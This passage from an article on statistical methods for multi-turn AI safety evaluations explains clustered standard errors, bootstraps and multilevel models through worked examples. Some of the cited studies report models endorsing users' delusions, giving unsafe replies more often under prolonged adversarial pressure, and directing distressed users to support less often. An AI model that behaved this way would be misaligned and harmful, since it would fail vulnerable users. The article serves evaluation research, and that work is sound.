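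Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. None of the 95% intervals in his main analyses clearly indicated a falling hazard. When he used runs from different batches, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the five leading models he could test this way in the newer one. When he used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten leading models had an interval that indicated a rising hazard.

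The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore much weaker than the case against a falling one. Zhao's test assumes that runs of the same task are independent given its difficulty, that difficulty does not vary systematically with length, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder from the start, the hazard could appear to rise even if the risk stays constant during each task. To check this, testers would need to run the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

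## Clustered standard errors and resampling whole conversations

The simplest way to handle dependence between turns is to reduce each conversation to one number and analyse those numbers as ordinary observations. This works no matter how similar the turns within a conversation are, as long as the conversations are independent of each other.

A study can score each conversation as a whole. Liu, Zheng and colleagues did this in a 2026 workshop paper, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, which tested ways to stop a model from going along with a user's unsupported beliefs. They ran 12-turn conversations with nine synthetic users under three policies: repeated grounding messages, a one-time safety framing, and no intervention. Other models gave each of the 27 conversations a single score from −1 to 4, with higher scores meaning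 more endorsement of such beliefs. The average score was 0.55 points lower with repeated grounding than with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73).

The same nine users appeared under every policy, so this comparison rests on nine differences. If grounding had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Liu and colleagues compared the average difference with the averages from all 512 ways of assigning signs to the nine differences. The *p*-value of 0.0078 means that 4 of the 512 averages were at least as extreme as the one observed. With nine users, this test cannot give a *p*-value below 2/512, or 0.0039, however many turns each conversation has.

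One verdict per conversation can't show at which of the 12 turns a model began to fail, and it may not show how often the model failed. In the invented test, scoring each conversation by whether it had any failure gives the per-conversation rate of 35%, but it counts a conversation with eight failures the same as one with two.

A tester who wants the per-turn rate can instead average the failure rates of the conversations, which gives the standard error of 1.3 percentage points calculated earlier. When the conversations are equally long, reducing 1,000 scores to 40 loses no precision for the overall rate, because the extra turns make each of the 40 rates more precise. The method doesn't work for questions about individual turns, such as whether failures become more common late in a conversation. If the conversations differ in length, the plain average also no longer equals the per-turn rate.

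### The clustered standard error

The *clustered standard error* keeps every turn in the analysis and assumes independence only between conversations. Suppose conversation *c* has *m_c* turns and *T_c* failures. At the overall rate *p̂* it would have *m_c p̂* failures, so its deviation is

$$e_c = T_c - m_c\,\hat p$$

The error in the estimated rate is the sum of all such deviations from the true rate, divided by the number of turns *n*. Because the conversations are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances. The tester sees each conversation only once and uses its squared deviation as a rough estimate of its variance. This gives

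$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c e_c^2}$$

In the invented test, each conversation would have 1.25 failures at the overall rate.

| Failures | Conversations | Deviation | Sum of squared deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26 | −1.25 | 40.63 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 15.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| 7 | 1 | 5.75 | 33.06 |
| 8 | 1 | 6.75 | 45.56 |
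| **All** | **40** | | **163.50** |

The square root of 163.5 is 12.8, and dividing by 1,000 turns gives a standard error of 1.28 percentage points. A small correction for the number of conversations, explained below, raises it to 1.3. The naive formula gives 0.7. With 39 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.02 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval is 2.4% to 7.6%.

Miller writes this formula as the naive variance plus a term for every pair of scores in a cluster. Squaring a conversation's deviation produces both parts. In the invented test, the squared deviations of the single turns add up to 47.5, and using only these would give the naive standard error. The products of different turns in the same conversation add another 116. The sum includes every pair of turns in a conversation, however far apart, so the tester doesn't need to estimate an ICC.

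The formula also works for conversations of unequal length. In the second invented test, the ten 70-turn conversations had five failures each, compared with 3.5 expected from the overall rate, and the thirty 10-turn conversations had none, compared with 0.5 expected. The squared deviations add up to 30, which gives a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points. This is below the naive 0.69 because every long conversation had exactly five failures, when chance would make the counts vary far more.

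Miller measured the difference between clustered and naive standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models available in 2024.

| Benchmark | Cluster | Questions per cluster | Clustered error divided by naive error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 16 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3.3 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | Translations of one question | 10 | 1.88 |

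If the clusters in each benchmark were equal in size, these ratios would correspond to ICCs of roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. So RACE-H has a small ratio both because its clusters are smaller and because its questions are less alike. The ratios show how large the correction could be for models of that time, but they don't predict the ratio for conversations, where the dependence has a different source.

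Current evaluation software can make the correction, but the user may have to request it. Inspect is an open-source evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's confidence interval by default uses the *t* distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of scores, or than the number of clusters if the user names a clustering variable. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends reporting at least accuracy and its standard error for pass-or-fail results. A tester who enters every turn as a separate score and reports only these two figures, without naming the conversation as the cluster, will still publish a naive standard error. Inspect averages repeated answers to the same question before computing the error, as Anthropic notes in its summary of Miller's paper.

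### Resampling conversations

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and checking how much the result varies. For conversations, the steps are:

1. Draw 40 conversations at random from the 40 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the turns of every conversation drawn, and calculate the failure rate.
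3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the 95% interval.

In the invented test, this gives an interval of about 2.7% to 7.7%. The interval extends further above 5% than below it because drawing the worst conversations several times raises the rate more than leaving them out lowers it.

If single turns were drawn instead of whole conversations, the eight failures of the worst conversation would enter the samples separately, as if they came from eight unrelated conversations. The number of failures in a sample would then vary exactly as it does with 1,000 independent turns, and the bootstrap would reproduce the naive standard error of 0.69 percentage points.

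Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, since the formula gives nearly the same answer with less work. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two failure rates or the median turn of the first failure. For these, the tester only has to replace the calculation in step 2.

Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on the job-search company's engineering blog, uses the same method for inputs that a tester runs several times, drawing inputs and keeping all the runs of each. The post also notes that the interval is for the expected accuracy, not for the result of one future test. In the invented example, a second test of 40 conversations would have its own sampling error, so the difference between the two results has a standard error √2 times that of a single result. The second test could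 easily give any rate between about 1.3% and 8.7% even if the model had not changed.

After drawing the conversations, a *hierarchical bootstrap* also draws turns at random within each one. The observed rates of the 40 conversations already vary partly because each has only 25 turns, so drawing turns again counts that part of the variation nearly twice. In the invented test, this raises the standard error from 1.28 to about 1.43 percentage points. If the turns were fully independent, the hierarchical bootstrap would make the standard error about 40% too large.

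### When there are few conversations

The clustered standard error is reliable when there are many conversations, but on average it is too small when there are few. One reason is that the tester measures deviations from the observed failure rate, which is an average of the same conversations and so lies closer to them than the true rate does. With *k* conversations of equal length, the sum of squared deviations is on average (*k*−1)/*k* of what it would be around the true rate. Multiplying the variance by *k*/(*k*−1) corrects this. The correction adds 2.6% to the variance for 40 conversations and 25% for five.

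The standard error is also an uncertain estimate. By chance, some samples contain conversations that are unusually similar to one another, which makes their intervals too narrow. The *t* distribution allows for this, with *k*−1 degrees of freedom for *k* conversations. Basing the degrees of freedom on 1,000 turns instead would remove the allowance, because with 999 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 1.96, the same as for the normal distribution.

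The table shows the combined effect of leaving out both corrections, for conversations of equal length whose failure counts follow a bell curve.

| Conversations | Coverage without corrections | Extra width needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 85% | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 22% |
| 20 | 93% | 10% |
| 40 | 94% | 5% |

Failure counts rarely follow a bell curve, so the real coverage is often lower. In the invented test, most conversations have no failures and a few have many. If conversations in general were distributed like these 40, the corrected interval would have roughly 93% coverage, based on a standard adjustment for skewness. In about five out of six misses, the interval would lie entirely below the true rate, which is the more dangerous error in safety testing. A sample without any of the worst conversations has both a low failure rate and a small standard error, so its interval is narrow and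 centered too low.

The central limit theorem (CLT) is the result that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept intervals based on it for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but argue that with fewer than a few hundred, the error bars are usually far too small. For a test with multi-turn conversations, the number to compare with that threshold is closer to the number of conversations than to the number of turns, so 1,000 turns from 40 conversations are a small test.

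Anglin first simulated independent texts. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy in only 66% of samples of 20 texts and 40% of samples of 10. The ordinary bootstrap did no better (66% and 38%). About 60% of 10-text samples contain no errors, and both methods then give an interval of zero width at 100%. The Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before the calculation, had coverage near or above 95%.

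Anglin then compared methods for texts grouped by writer. To stabilise the bootstraps, she added an artificial writer with one correct and one incorrect text. The table compares the bootstraps with the Agresti-Coull results given earlier, again for 20 writers with about 30 texts each:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---:|
| Bootstrap of whole writers | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |
| Agresti-Coull with effective sample size | 93.0% |
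| The same, with the *t* correction | 94.7% |

Without the artificial writer, the bootstrap of whole writers stayed below 95% with up to 50 writers and fell below 90% with fewer than 20.

Anglin recommends the hierarchical bootstrap when writers have many texts and a *t*-corrected formula isn't available. But its good result may be partly luck. With 20 writers, resampling only whole writers gives an interval about 9% too narrow because it lacks the two corrections for few clusters. Resampling texts within each writer as well widens the interval by about 10% in this setting, which cancels the error. With three texts per writer, the same step widens it by about 22%, and Anglin found the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals too wide there. A tester with conversations of equal length can avoid this problem by using the clustered standard error with the *t* correction.

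Economists have worked on the few-cluster problem for longer, because they often compare a small number of states or regions. Cameron and Miller's *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015) warns that "few" can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50 clusters, and that the threshold is higher when cluster sizes are very unequal. One long conversation among many short ones can dominate the sum of squares, so the standard error from 40 conversations may be no more reliable than one from ten. Schessl's study had only four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the data, so no formula could produce a trustworthy interval for users in general.

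The guide discusses the *wild cluster bootstrap* as a remedy, and so does *Clustered and Robust Inference*, a more recent textbook chapter. This bootstrap keeps every cluster in every sample and changes the signs of the deviations. Suppose a tester runs two models on the same 12 scenarios and wants to know whether their failure rates differ:

1. Assume that there is no difference, and calculate how far each scenario's result deviates from that assumption.
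2. For each scenario, flip a coin and either keep or reverse the sign of all its deviations together.
3. Calculate the difference between the models again, and divide it by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

All the deviations in a scenario change sign together, which preserves the correlation between them. For a simple average of differences, this is equivalent to the sign-flipping test of Liu and colleagues, and it has the same limit when there are very few clusters. Five clusters allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the two-sided *p*-value can't go below 0.06 and no result can be significant at the 5% level. To get around this, some versions multiply the deviations by numbers from a larger set.

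The wild bootstrap suits comparisons between models better than a single low failure rate, because reversing signs assumes that a deviation is about as likely to be positive as negative. This is plausible for the difference between two similar models. In the invented test, however, the worst conversation is 6.75 failures above average, while no conversation can be more than 1.25 below, which is where a conversation with no failures falls.

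### At which level to cluster

Clustering by conversation is wrong if the conversations themselves are not independent. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2022), Abadie, Athey, Imbens and Wooldridge argue that the level of clustering should depend on whether the researcher sampled whole groups or assigned a treatment to whole groups. They argue that correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to cluster. Researchers had commonly clustered whenever they found such correlation, or had used the largest groups available to be safe.

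In one simulation, Anglin drew 1,200 texts individually from the whole population, and the unadjusted intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time, even though texts by the same writer were alike. Similarly, a company that picks 1,000 single replies at random from millions of logged conversations can use the naive formula, but it has to cluster the standard errors if it picks 40 conversations and scores all their replies.

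For conversations that share a scenario, the right level depends on where the scenarios came from. Suppose the invented test used eight scenarios with five conversations each. Four scenarios produced no failures, and the other four produced 18, 16, 9 and 7. The same 50 failures then support three different intervals:

| How the tester chose the scenarios | Analysis | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|
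| The eight are the only ones of interest | Compare conversations within each scenario | 2.8% to 7.2% |
| A new scenario for every conversation | Cluster by conversation | 2.4% to 7.6% |
| The eight are a sample of many | Cluster by scenario | 0% to 10% |

The middle row is included for comparison and would apply only if the tester had drawn 40 scenarios. The first row assumes that another test would use the same eight scenarios, so differences between scenarios are not a source of error. The last row assumes that another test would use eight different scenarios, which might include more or fewer that cause trouble. Its interval is wide partly because the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios and partly because eight clusters leave only seven degrees of freedom. If conversations from the same scenario were no more alike than conversations from different ones, clustering by scenario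 would typically widen the margin of error only from ±2.6 to ±3.1 percentage points, a small increase given the serious error it protects against.

The same reasoning applies to simulated users. If the tester wrote eight personas to represent a large population of users, the persona is the unit to cluster by. When every persona is paired with every scenario, conversations can be related through either one. *Two-way clustering* accounts for both by adding the variance clustered by scenario to the variance clustered by persona, then subtracting the variance clustered by their combination, which the sum includes twice. But if one model with one set of instructions plays the user in every conversation, there is only one cluster. The data then contain no information about how the result would change with another simulated user, so the failure rate applies only to the one the tester used.

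Branching conversations are harder to classify. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests. In their shorter experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the request. A second copy of the model, playing a persistent user, wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until the tree had 2,048 final replies. Salmani and Lewis grew ten trees for each model and request. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 38–61% at the last.

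Their ten trees contain 20,480 final replies, which would give a margin of error of about ±0.7 percentage points if the replies were treated as independent. But half the final replies in a tree descend from the same first reply, and many share most of their history. Every tree starts with the same request, and chance first enters with the first reply, so a tree's two first replies should be no more alike than first replies from different trees. The right clusters are therefore the 20 independent branches that start from those first replies, each with 1,024 final replies. If replies in the same branch had an average correlation of only 0.05, the margin would be about ±5 points. The first-turn rates don't have this dependence, but each comes from just 20 replies.

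An uncertainty of 5 points would not change the main finding, since safety fell by at least 39 points in every case, but it would make differences of a few points between the models hard to interpret. Salmani and Lewis do not rank the models, and they report the rates without intervals.

The study's longer experiment had 50 conversations in each of 50 trees, or 2,500 per model and request. The paper describes each conversation both as a single unbranched path and as a sample from a tree, so it is unclear whether conversations in the same tree share early replies. The tree is the cluster if they do, and the conversation is the cluster if each one starts afresh from the request. Clustering by tree is safe in both cases and still leaves 50 clusters. Neither choice justifies generalizing to other harmful requests, because the study used only two and did not draw them at random.

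### Comparisons within a conversation

Dependence can also make the naive standard error too large. Suppose a tester inserts a safety reminder before a random half of the turns in every conversation and compares the failure rates with and without it. A difficult scenario raises both rates by about the same amount, so its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. Only the variation within conversations remains, which is a share 1−*ρ* of the total. If all turns in a conversation are equally correlated, the variance of the difference is

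$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) = \frac{4\,p(1-p)}{n}\,(1-\rho)$$

and the naive formula leaves out the last factor. With the invented test's ICC of 0.105, the naive standard error is 1.38 percentage points and the correct one 1.30. With an ICC of 0.5, the naive error would be 41% too large. Multiplying by the square root of the design effect would be a worse mistake, since it would raise the error in the invented test to 2.6 points, twice the correct value.

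The shared part cancels only if it affects both groups of turns equally. Suppose the tester compares the first half of each conversation with the second, and failures come in runs because of carry-over. Most runs fall entirely in one half, so they don't cancel. With the first-order pattern that fits the invented test's design effect, the true standard error of this comparison would be about 1.7 times the naive one. The tester can get a valid standard error in either case by calculating the difference within each conversation and applying the ordinary formula to the 40 differences. Carry-over can still blur the comparison itself, because a reminder at one turn may still affect the next.

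To compare two models on the same scenarios, Miller similarly recommends subtracting their scores on each question and computing a clustered standard error from the differences. This reduces the variance more when the models tend to do badly on the same questions. In his example, the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Taking differences then reduces the variance by one half, though Miller mistakenly gives the reduction as one third.

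### Clustering in a large audit

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) shows how much difference clustering by conversation can make in practice. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In each one, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity, asked a question about a topic, and pressed twice for a direct answer, which produced three scored answers per conversation. Timoneda tested whether the user's identity changed the position a system took or how often it refused to take one.

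In his main tables, he treats the three answers in each conversation as independent, and in an appendix he repeats the analysis with standard errors clustered by conversation. Clustering at that level follows the rule about assignment, since he assigned identity to whole conversations. Variation shared by the answers in a conversation doesn't cancel when identities are compared, because all of those answers come from the same identity.

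Most of the conclusions survived. Clustering made most of the standard errors for the systems' positions larger, but none of the results for the main topics crossed the 5% threshold. The largest changes went in both directions:

- For Claude's refusals on abortion, the standard error rose from 0.009 to 0.015. The variance was nearly three times as large, close to the maximum for three answers, so Claude must usually have refused all three times or not at all.
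- For Grok, the effect of a user's views on abortion on its answers about gun control went from *p* = 0.001 to *p* = 0.022.
- For DeepSeek's refusals on Catalan independence, the *p*-value fell from 0.069 to 0.006, which made the result significant.

The DeepSeek result is a real case of negative correlation. The two *p*-values imply that clustering cut the standard error by about a third, which corresponds to a design effect of 0.44 and an ICC of about −0.28. Timoneda explains that DeepSeek's refusals varied more within conversations than between them. This is possibly because it tended to refuse at the same point in every conversation, such as the first question, and to answer under pressure. It refused 35% of the time on this topic, close to one answer in three.

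The clustered errors estimate how much the results would vary if Timoneda ran the same scripts again. Each identity had only one script per topic, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the identity. To measure the effect of wording, a tester would need to use several scripts for each identity and cluster the errors by script.

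## Multilevel models of failure

Clustered standard errors allow for correlation between turns but don't measure it. A *multilevel model* is a regression that estimates how much failure rates vary between scenarios and between conversations. It can also estimate quantities that a single rate doesn't provide, such as how often a typical conversation goes wrong, but it needs more assumptions.

### Building the regression

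*Logistic regression* predicts the *log-odds* of a failure, the natural logarithm of the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. Log-odds can take any value, so the regression can add up several influences without predicting a probability below 0 or above 1. A 5% failure rate corresponds to log-odds of −2.94. If every turn in the invented test has the same log-odds, the regression estimates them at −2.94 and gives the naive standard error, because it treats the 1,000 turns as independent.

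The next step gives each conversation its own log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_c}{1-\pi_c} = \beta_0 + u_c, \qquad u_c \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here *π_c* is the failure probability in conversation *c*, *β*₀ is the log-odds of failure in a typical conversation, and *u_c* is the *random intercept*, which is how much the log-odds in conversation *c* differ from *β*₀. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same method in defence testing, where the intercepts can account for differences between test days.

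The regression estimates only two numbers, *β*₀ and the standard deviation *σ*. For each candidate pair, the software calculates how probable the observed failure counts would be, averaging over all possible values of *u_c*, and chooses the pair that makes them most probable. For the invented test, this gives a *β*₀ of about −4.3 and a *σ* of about 2.0. A conversation one standard deviation above the typical one fails at about 9% of turns, and one that is one standard deviation below fails at about 0.2%.

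Conversations that start from the same scenario may also resemble one another, so the regression can include a random intercept for each scenario. Suppose again that the 40 conversations came from eight scenarios, four of which produced all the failures. An analysis of variance on the zeros and ones gives a variance of about 0.0028 between scenarios and about 0.0025 between conversations from the same scenario. The correlation is about 0.11 between two turns of the same conversation and 0.06 between turns of different conversations from the same scenario. Roughly half of the apparent difference between conversations comes from the scenarios, although eight scenarios are too few to measure this precisely.

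The tester can add the turn number as a predictor to test whether failures become more common as a conversation goes on. A coefficient of 0.05 per turn would make the odds of failure 3.3 times as high at turn 25 as at turn 1. This model assumes that the log-odds change by the same amount at every turn, so it would fit Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations poorly, where unsafe replies rose sharply at the second turn and then fell at the third. A separate coefficient for each turn number avoids the assumption, but 50 failures are too few to estimate 25 coefficients.

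### Nested and crossed effects

If each of eight scenarios has five conversations of its own, the conversations are *nested* in the scenarios. If the tester instead runs one conversation for each combination of eight scenarios and five personas, scenarios and personas are *crossed*, because every persona appears in every scenario. Both designs have 40 conversations. In the crossed design, two conversations can resemble one another because they share a scenario or a persona, so the regression needs an intercept for each scenario and each persona.

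If the tester numbers the conversations 1 to 5 within each scenario, the software may treat the eight conversations numbered 3 as one conversation. Giving each of the 40 conversations its own number prevents this mistake.

### Partial pooling

The worst conversation in the invented test failed at eight of its 25 turns, but that 32% rate probably overestimates its true failure probability. Most of the 40 conversations have much lower rates, and the one with the most failures probably had some bad luck as well as a high risk. A multilevel model therefore combines each conversation's results with those of all the others, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

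A simple version uses the variances from the analysis of variance. The weight on a conversation's own record is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m} = \frac{0.0050}{0.0050 + 0.0427/25} \approx 0.75$$

and the remaining weight goes to the overall rate of 5%. This gives the worst conversation an estimate of about 25%. With only five turns per conversation, the weight on its own record would fall to 0.37.

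The logistic regression moves the estimate less, to about 29%, because a standard deviation of 2.0 on the log-odds scale makes high rates less surprising. It also estimates a failure probability of about 1.1% for each conversation without failures, which is more believable than zero after only 25 turns.

These estimates help a tester decide which scenarios or conversations to investigate first. But partial pooling lowers the estimate even for a conversation in which the model really did break down, so the tester should read the transcript before attributing a bad result to chance.

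### The typical conversation and the average

The log-odds of −4.3 correspond to a failure rate of 1.3%, far below the 5% in the data. The 1.3% is the rate in a *typical conversation*, one whose random intercept is zero, and half of all conversations have a higher rate. The average rate is higher than 1.3% because a conversation's rate can be far above that figure but at most 1.3 percentage points below it.

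The difference is easy to calculate for an intercept of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical conversation then fails at 1.8% of turns. To find the average, multiply the failure rate at several points of the bell curve by the curve's height there, and add up the results:

| Standard deviations from the typical conversation | Failure rate | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
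| −2 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 0.72 |
| +1 | 7.6% | 24.2% | 1.84 |
| +2 | 26.9% | 5.4% | 1.45 |
| +3 | 62.2% | 0.4% | 0.28 |
| +4 | 88.1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **4.4** |

The average is 4.4%, more than twice the typical rate. A company needs the average to estimate how many bad replies to expect. The typical rate describes what an ordinary user is likely to experience, and a report that presents it as "the failure rate" will make the model look safer than it is.

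### Why the log-odds ICC does not belong in the design effect

With a standard deviation of 1.5, the variance between conversations is 2.25 on the log-odds scale. Software often reports an ICC on this scale:

$$\rho_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 3.29} = \frac{2.25}{2.25 + 3.29} \approx 0.41$$

The 3.29 comes from another way of describing logistic regression, in which each turn has a hidden continuous score and fails if that score exceeds a threshold. The random part of the score that differs from turn to turn follows a logistic distribution with a variance of 3.29. The log-odds ICC is therefore the correlation between two turns' hidden scores, not between their recorded failures.

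The design effect formula requires the correlation between the recorded zeros and ones. Most pairs of turns in the same conversation have hidden scores well below the threshold, and the differences between those scores do not appear in the data. Repeating the table's calculation with squared failure rates gives a variance of 0.0053 between conversations. Dividing this by 0.044 × 0.956 gives an ICC of 0.13.

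For conversations of 25 turns, the correct design effect is about 4.0, so 1,000 turns carry about as much information as 250 independent ones. Using the log-odds ICC of 0.41 would give a design effect of 10.7 and an effective sample size of 93. Converting a log-odds ICC to the probability scale requires the intercept as well as the standard deviation, so a reader cannot convert a published value without knowing how common the failures were.

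### What the regression adds to the invented test

The regression gives different answers for the average and the typical conversation:

| Quantity | Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average failure rate | Clustered standard error | 5.0% | 2.4% to 7.6% |
| Average failure rate | Multilevel model | 5.5% | 3% to 10% |
| Rate in a typical conversation | Multilevel model | 1.3% | 0.4% to 4% |

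The multilevel estimate of the average is half a percentage point higher because the model assumes a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2.0, about one conversation in 60 should fail at more than half of its turns. None of the 40 conversations in the test did, but that would happen about half the time even if the assumption were correct, so the data neither confirm nor rule out such conversations.

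The ICC of the zeros and ones is even more sensitive to the assumption. The fitted regression implies a value of 0.23, more than twice the 0.105 from the analysis of variance. The estimate of *σ* is also imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 3.

The regression also fails to match the number of conversations with exactly one failure. It predicts about seven, and the test had none. If the regression is right, the chance of seeing none is less than one in a thousand. In a real test, this mismatch would suggest carry-over, because a model that tends to repeat its mistakes will rarely make only one. Clustered standard errors are valid with or without carry-over, but they don't show whether it is present.

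### Delusions and distress in 4,200 conversations

*Lost in Delusion* used 30 personas based on real cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. A language model played each persona in 16-turn conversations with six other language models. The user became steadily more distressed and hinted at self-harm or harming others in the last four turns. Each conversation had two matching versions, one with a delusion and one without. An automated judge scored every reply on measures that included whether it directed the user to professional or other support.

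The main regressions have random intercepts for the persona and the conversation. Their predictors are the phase of distress, the delusion, the pace of escalation and the language model. The paper describes the conversations as nested in personas but calls the two intercepts crossed. Nested and crossed intercepts give the same result here as long as every conversation has its own label.

At mild distress, the odds that a model directed the user to support were 1.62 times as high with a delusion as without one. In the last phase, when support mattered most, the regression multiplies this ratio by 0.39, which gives 0.63, so delusions made models less likely to direct the user to support. The reversal remained with a second judge, although the multiplier was then 0.72.

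The effect of delusions differs widely between the language models, which the single ratio of 0.63 does not show. In the last phase, OLMo-3-7B intervened in 37.2% of its replies when there was no delusion and in 8.3% when there was one. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 63% to 71%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened in nearly every reply either way. The published formula has only one effect of delusions for all six models, so the ratio describes none of them well.

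The effect of a delusion also seems to differ between personas. Some open models intervened much less when the user claimed a divine mission than when the user was in love with the chatbot, and each persona had only one kind of delusion. With only a random intercept, some personas can receive more interventions than others, but a delusion must change the log-odds by the same amount for all of them. A *random slope* would let that change vary. Without one, the standard error for the effect of delusions is probably too small, because only 30 personas provide evidence about how the effect varies. The paper's comparison of matched conversations supports the direction of the main findings without requiring the effect to be the same for every persona.

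### Replies to signals of suicide risk

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32B. Each client had seven statements, each disclosing one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. Participants phrased the statements in their own words and marked whether each reply acknowledged the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the user to seek help, named a specific resource, or invited the user to continue talking.

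The study collected 829 replies. Its regressions include turn number and the type of risk factor as predictors. They also have crossed random intercepts for participant and statement, because many participants used the same 35 statements.

OLMo-2-32B invited the user to continue in only 14% of replies, and invitations became rarer as conversations went on. For a disclosure of past self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from 5% at the first turn to 0.8% at the seventh. Judd and colleagues describe their estimates as population averages, but the published coefficients reproduce them only if both random intercepts are zero, so they are rates for a typical participant and a typical statement. Averaging over participants and statements, using the published variances, gives higher probabilities of about 12% at the first turn and 2.5% at the seventh, which is still a large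 decline.

Each statement had a fixed place in its client's sequence, so the evidence about turn number comes from comparing 35 statements, not 829 independent replies. The statement intercept is therefore essential to a valid standard error. The regression has no intercept for the conversation, although each participant held about three conversations. Replies from the same conversation may be more alike than the regression allows for.

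The participant intercepts are also hard to interpret because the same person wrote the messages and judged the replies. For invitations, the variance was 2.01 between participants and 0.65 between statements. Some participants may have written messages that drew more invitations, or they may have been more willing to count a reply as an invitation.

### When failures are rare or conversations few

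Logistic regression has no finite best estimate for a group's coefficient when the group has no failures or only failures, a problem called *separation*. If the group has no failures, a coefficient of −10 fits better than −5, and −20 fits better still. In the suicide-risk study, nearly every reply encouraged the user to seek help, and the estimated coefficient for disclosures of a past psychiatric hospitalisation was 234, with a standard error of more than 6 million. Judd and colleagues warn readers not to rely on that regression.

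*Lost in Delusion* had the same problem because the two safest models it tested never enabled harm in the basic version of the test. Some of its standard errors are unreliable as a result, and two of its additional regressions found no solution.

When there are few conversations, the variance between them is also hard to estimate, and the usual method tends to underestimate it, which makes intervals too narrow. *Bayesian* methods can help with both problems. They combine the data with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible different values are before the test. The prior keeps coefficient estimates from growing without limit, and the resulting interval accounts for uncertainty about the variance. However, when there are few conversations or failures, the result may depend heavily on the prior.

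### HiBayES and NIST's models

UK AISI has published software for Bayesian multilevel models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The paper argues mainly that partial pooling keeps estimates stable when data are scarce, whereas ordinary *t*-tests need larger samples.

The first worked example from Luettgau and colleagues shows less of an advantage than they claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and the regression gave 95% intervals for its accuracy of 44% to 49% on coding and 83% to 85% on reasoning. The usual formula for independent answers gives almost the same 95% intervals, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say their intervals are much wider than the ordinary standard errors, which they consider misleadingly narrow, but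 they are comparing a 95% interval with a single standard error.

The intervals agree because this regression has no term for groups of related questions within a domain, such as questions about the same passage in the reasoning benchmark RACE-H. A Bayesian regression of conversation data with no term for the conversation would also treat the turns as independent and produce a naive interval.

The prior in this example also assumes that domains are similar, giving only a 5% chance that the standard deviation between them exceeds 0.2 on the log-odds scale, yet the two domains differed by 1.8. With thousands of items the data outweigh this prior, but with ten items per domain the prior could pull the two estimates much too close together.

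Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky when data are scarce, because a very small test produces an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. Testers are therefore more likely to call a model equivalent when they have less data on it.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied multilevel logistic models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simple averages, but it gave narrower intervals for accuracy on all questions similar to those in the benchmarks. NIST notes that this precision depends on additional assumptions, which the regression provides some ways to check.

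NIST's results also show that the separate variances can distinguish tasks with similar average accuracy. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to any one question were more consistent, but accuracy varied more from question to question. Similarly, two language models can have the same per-turn failure rate even though one fails persistently in a few scenarios, which the developer can try to fix, and the other fails occasionally in all of them.

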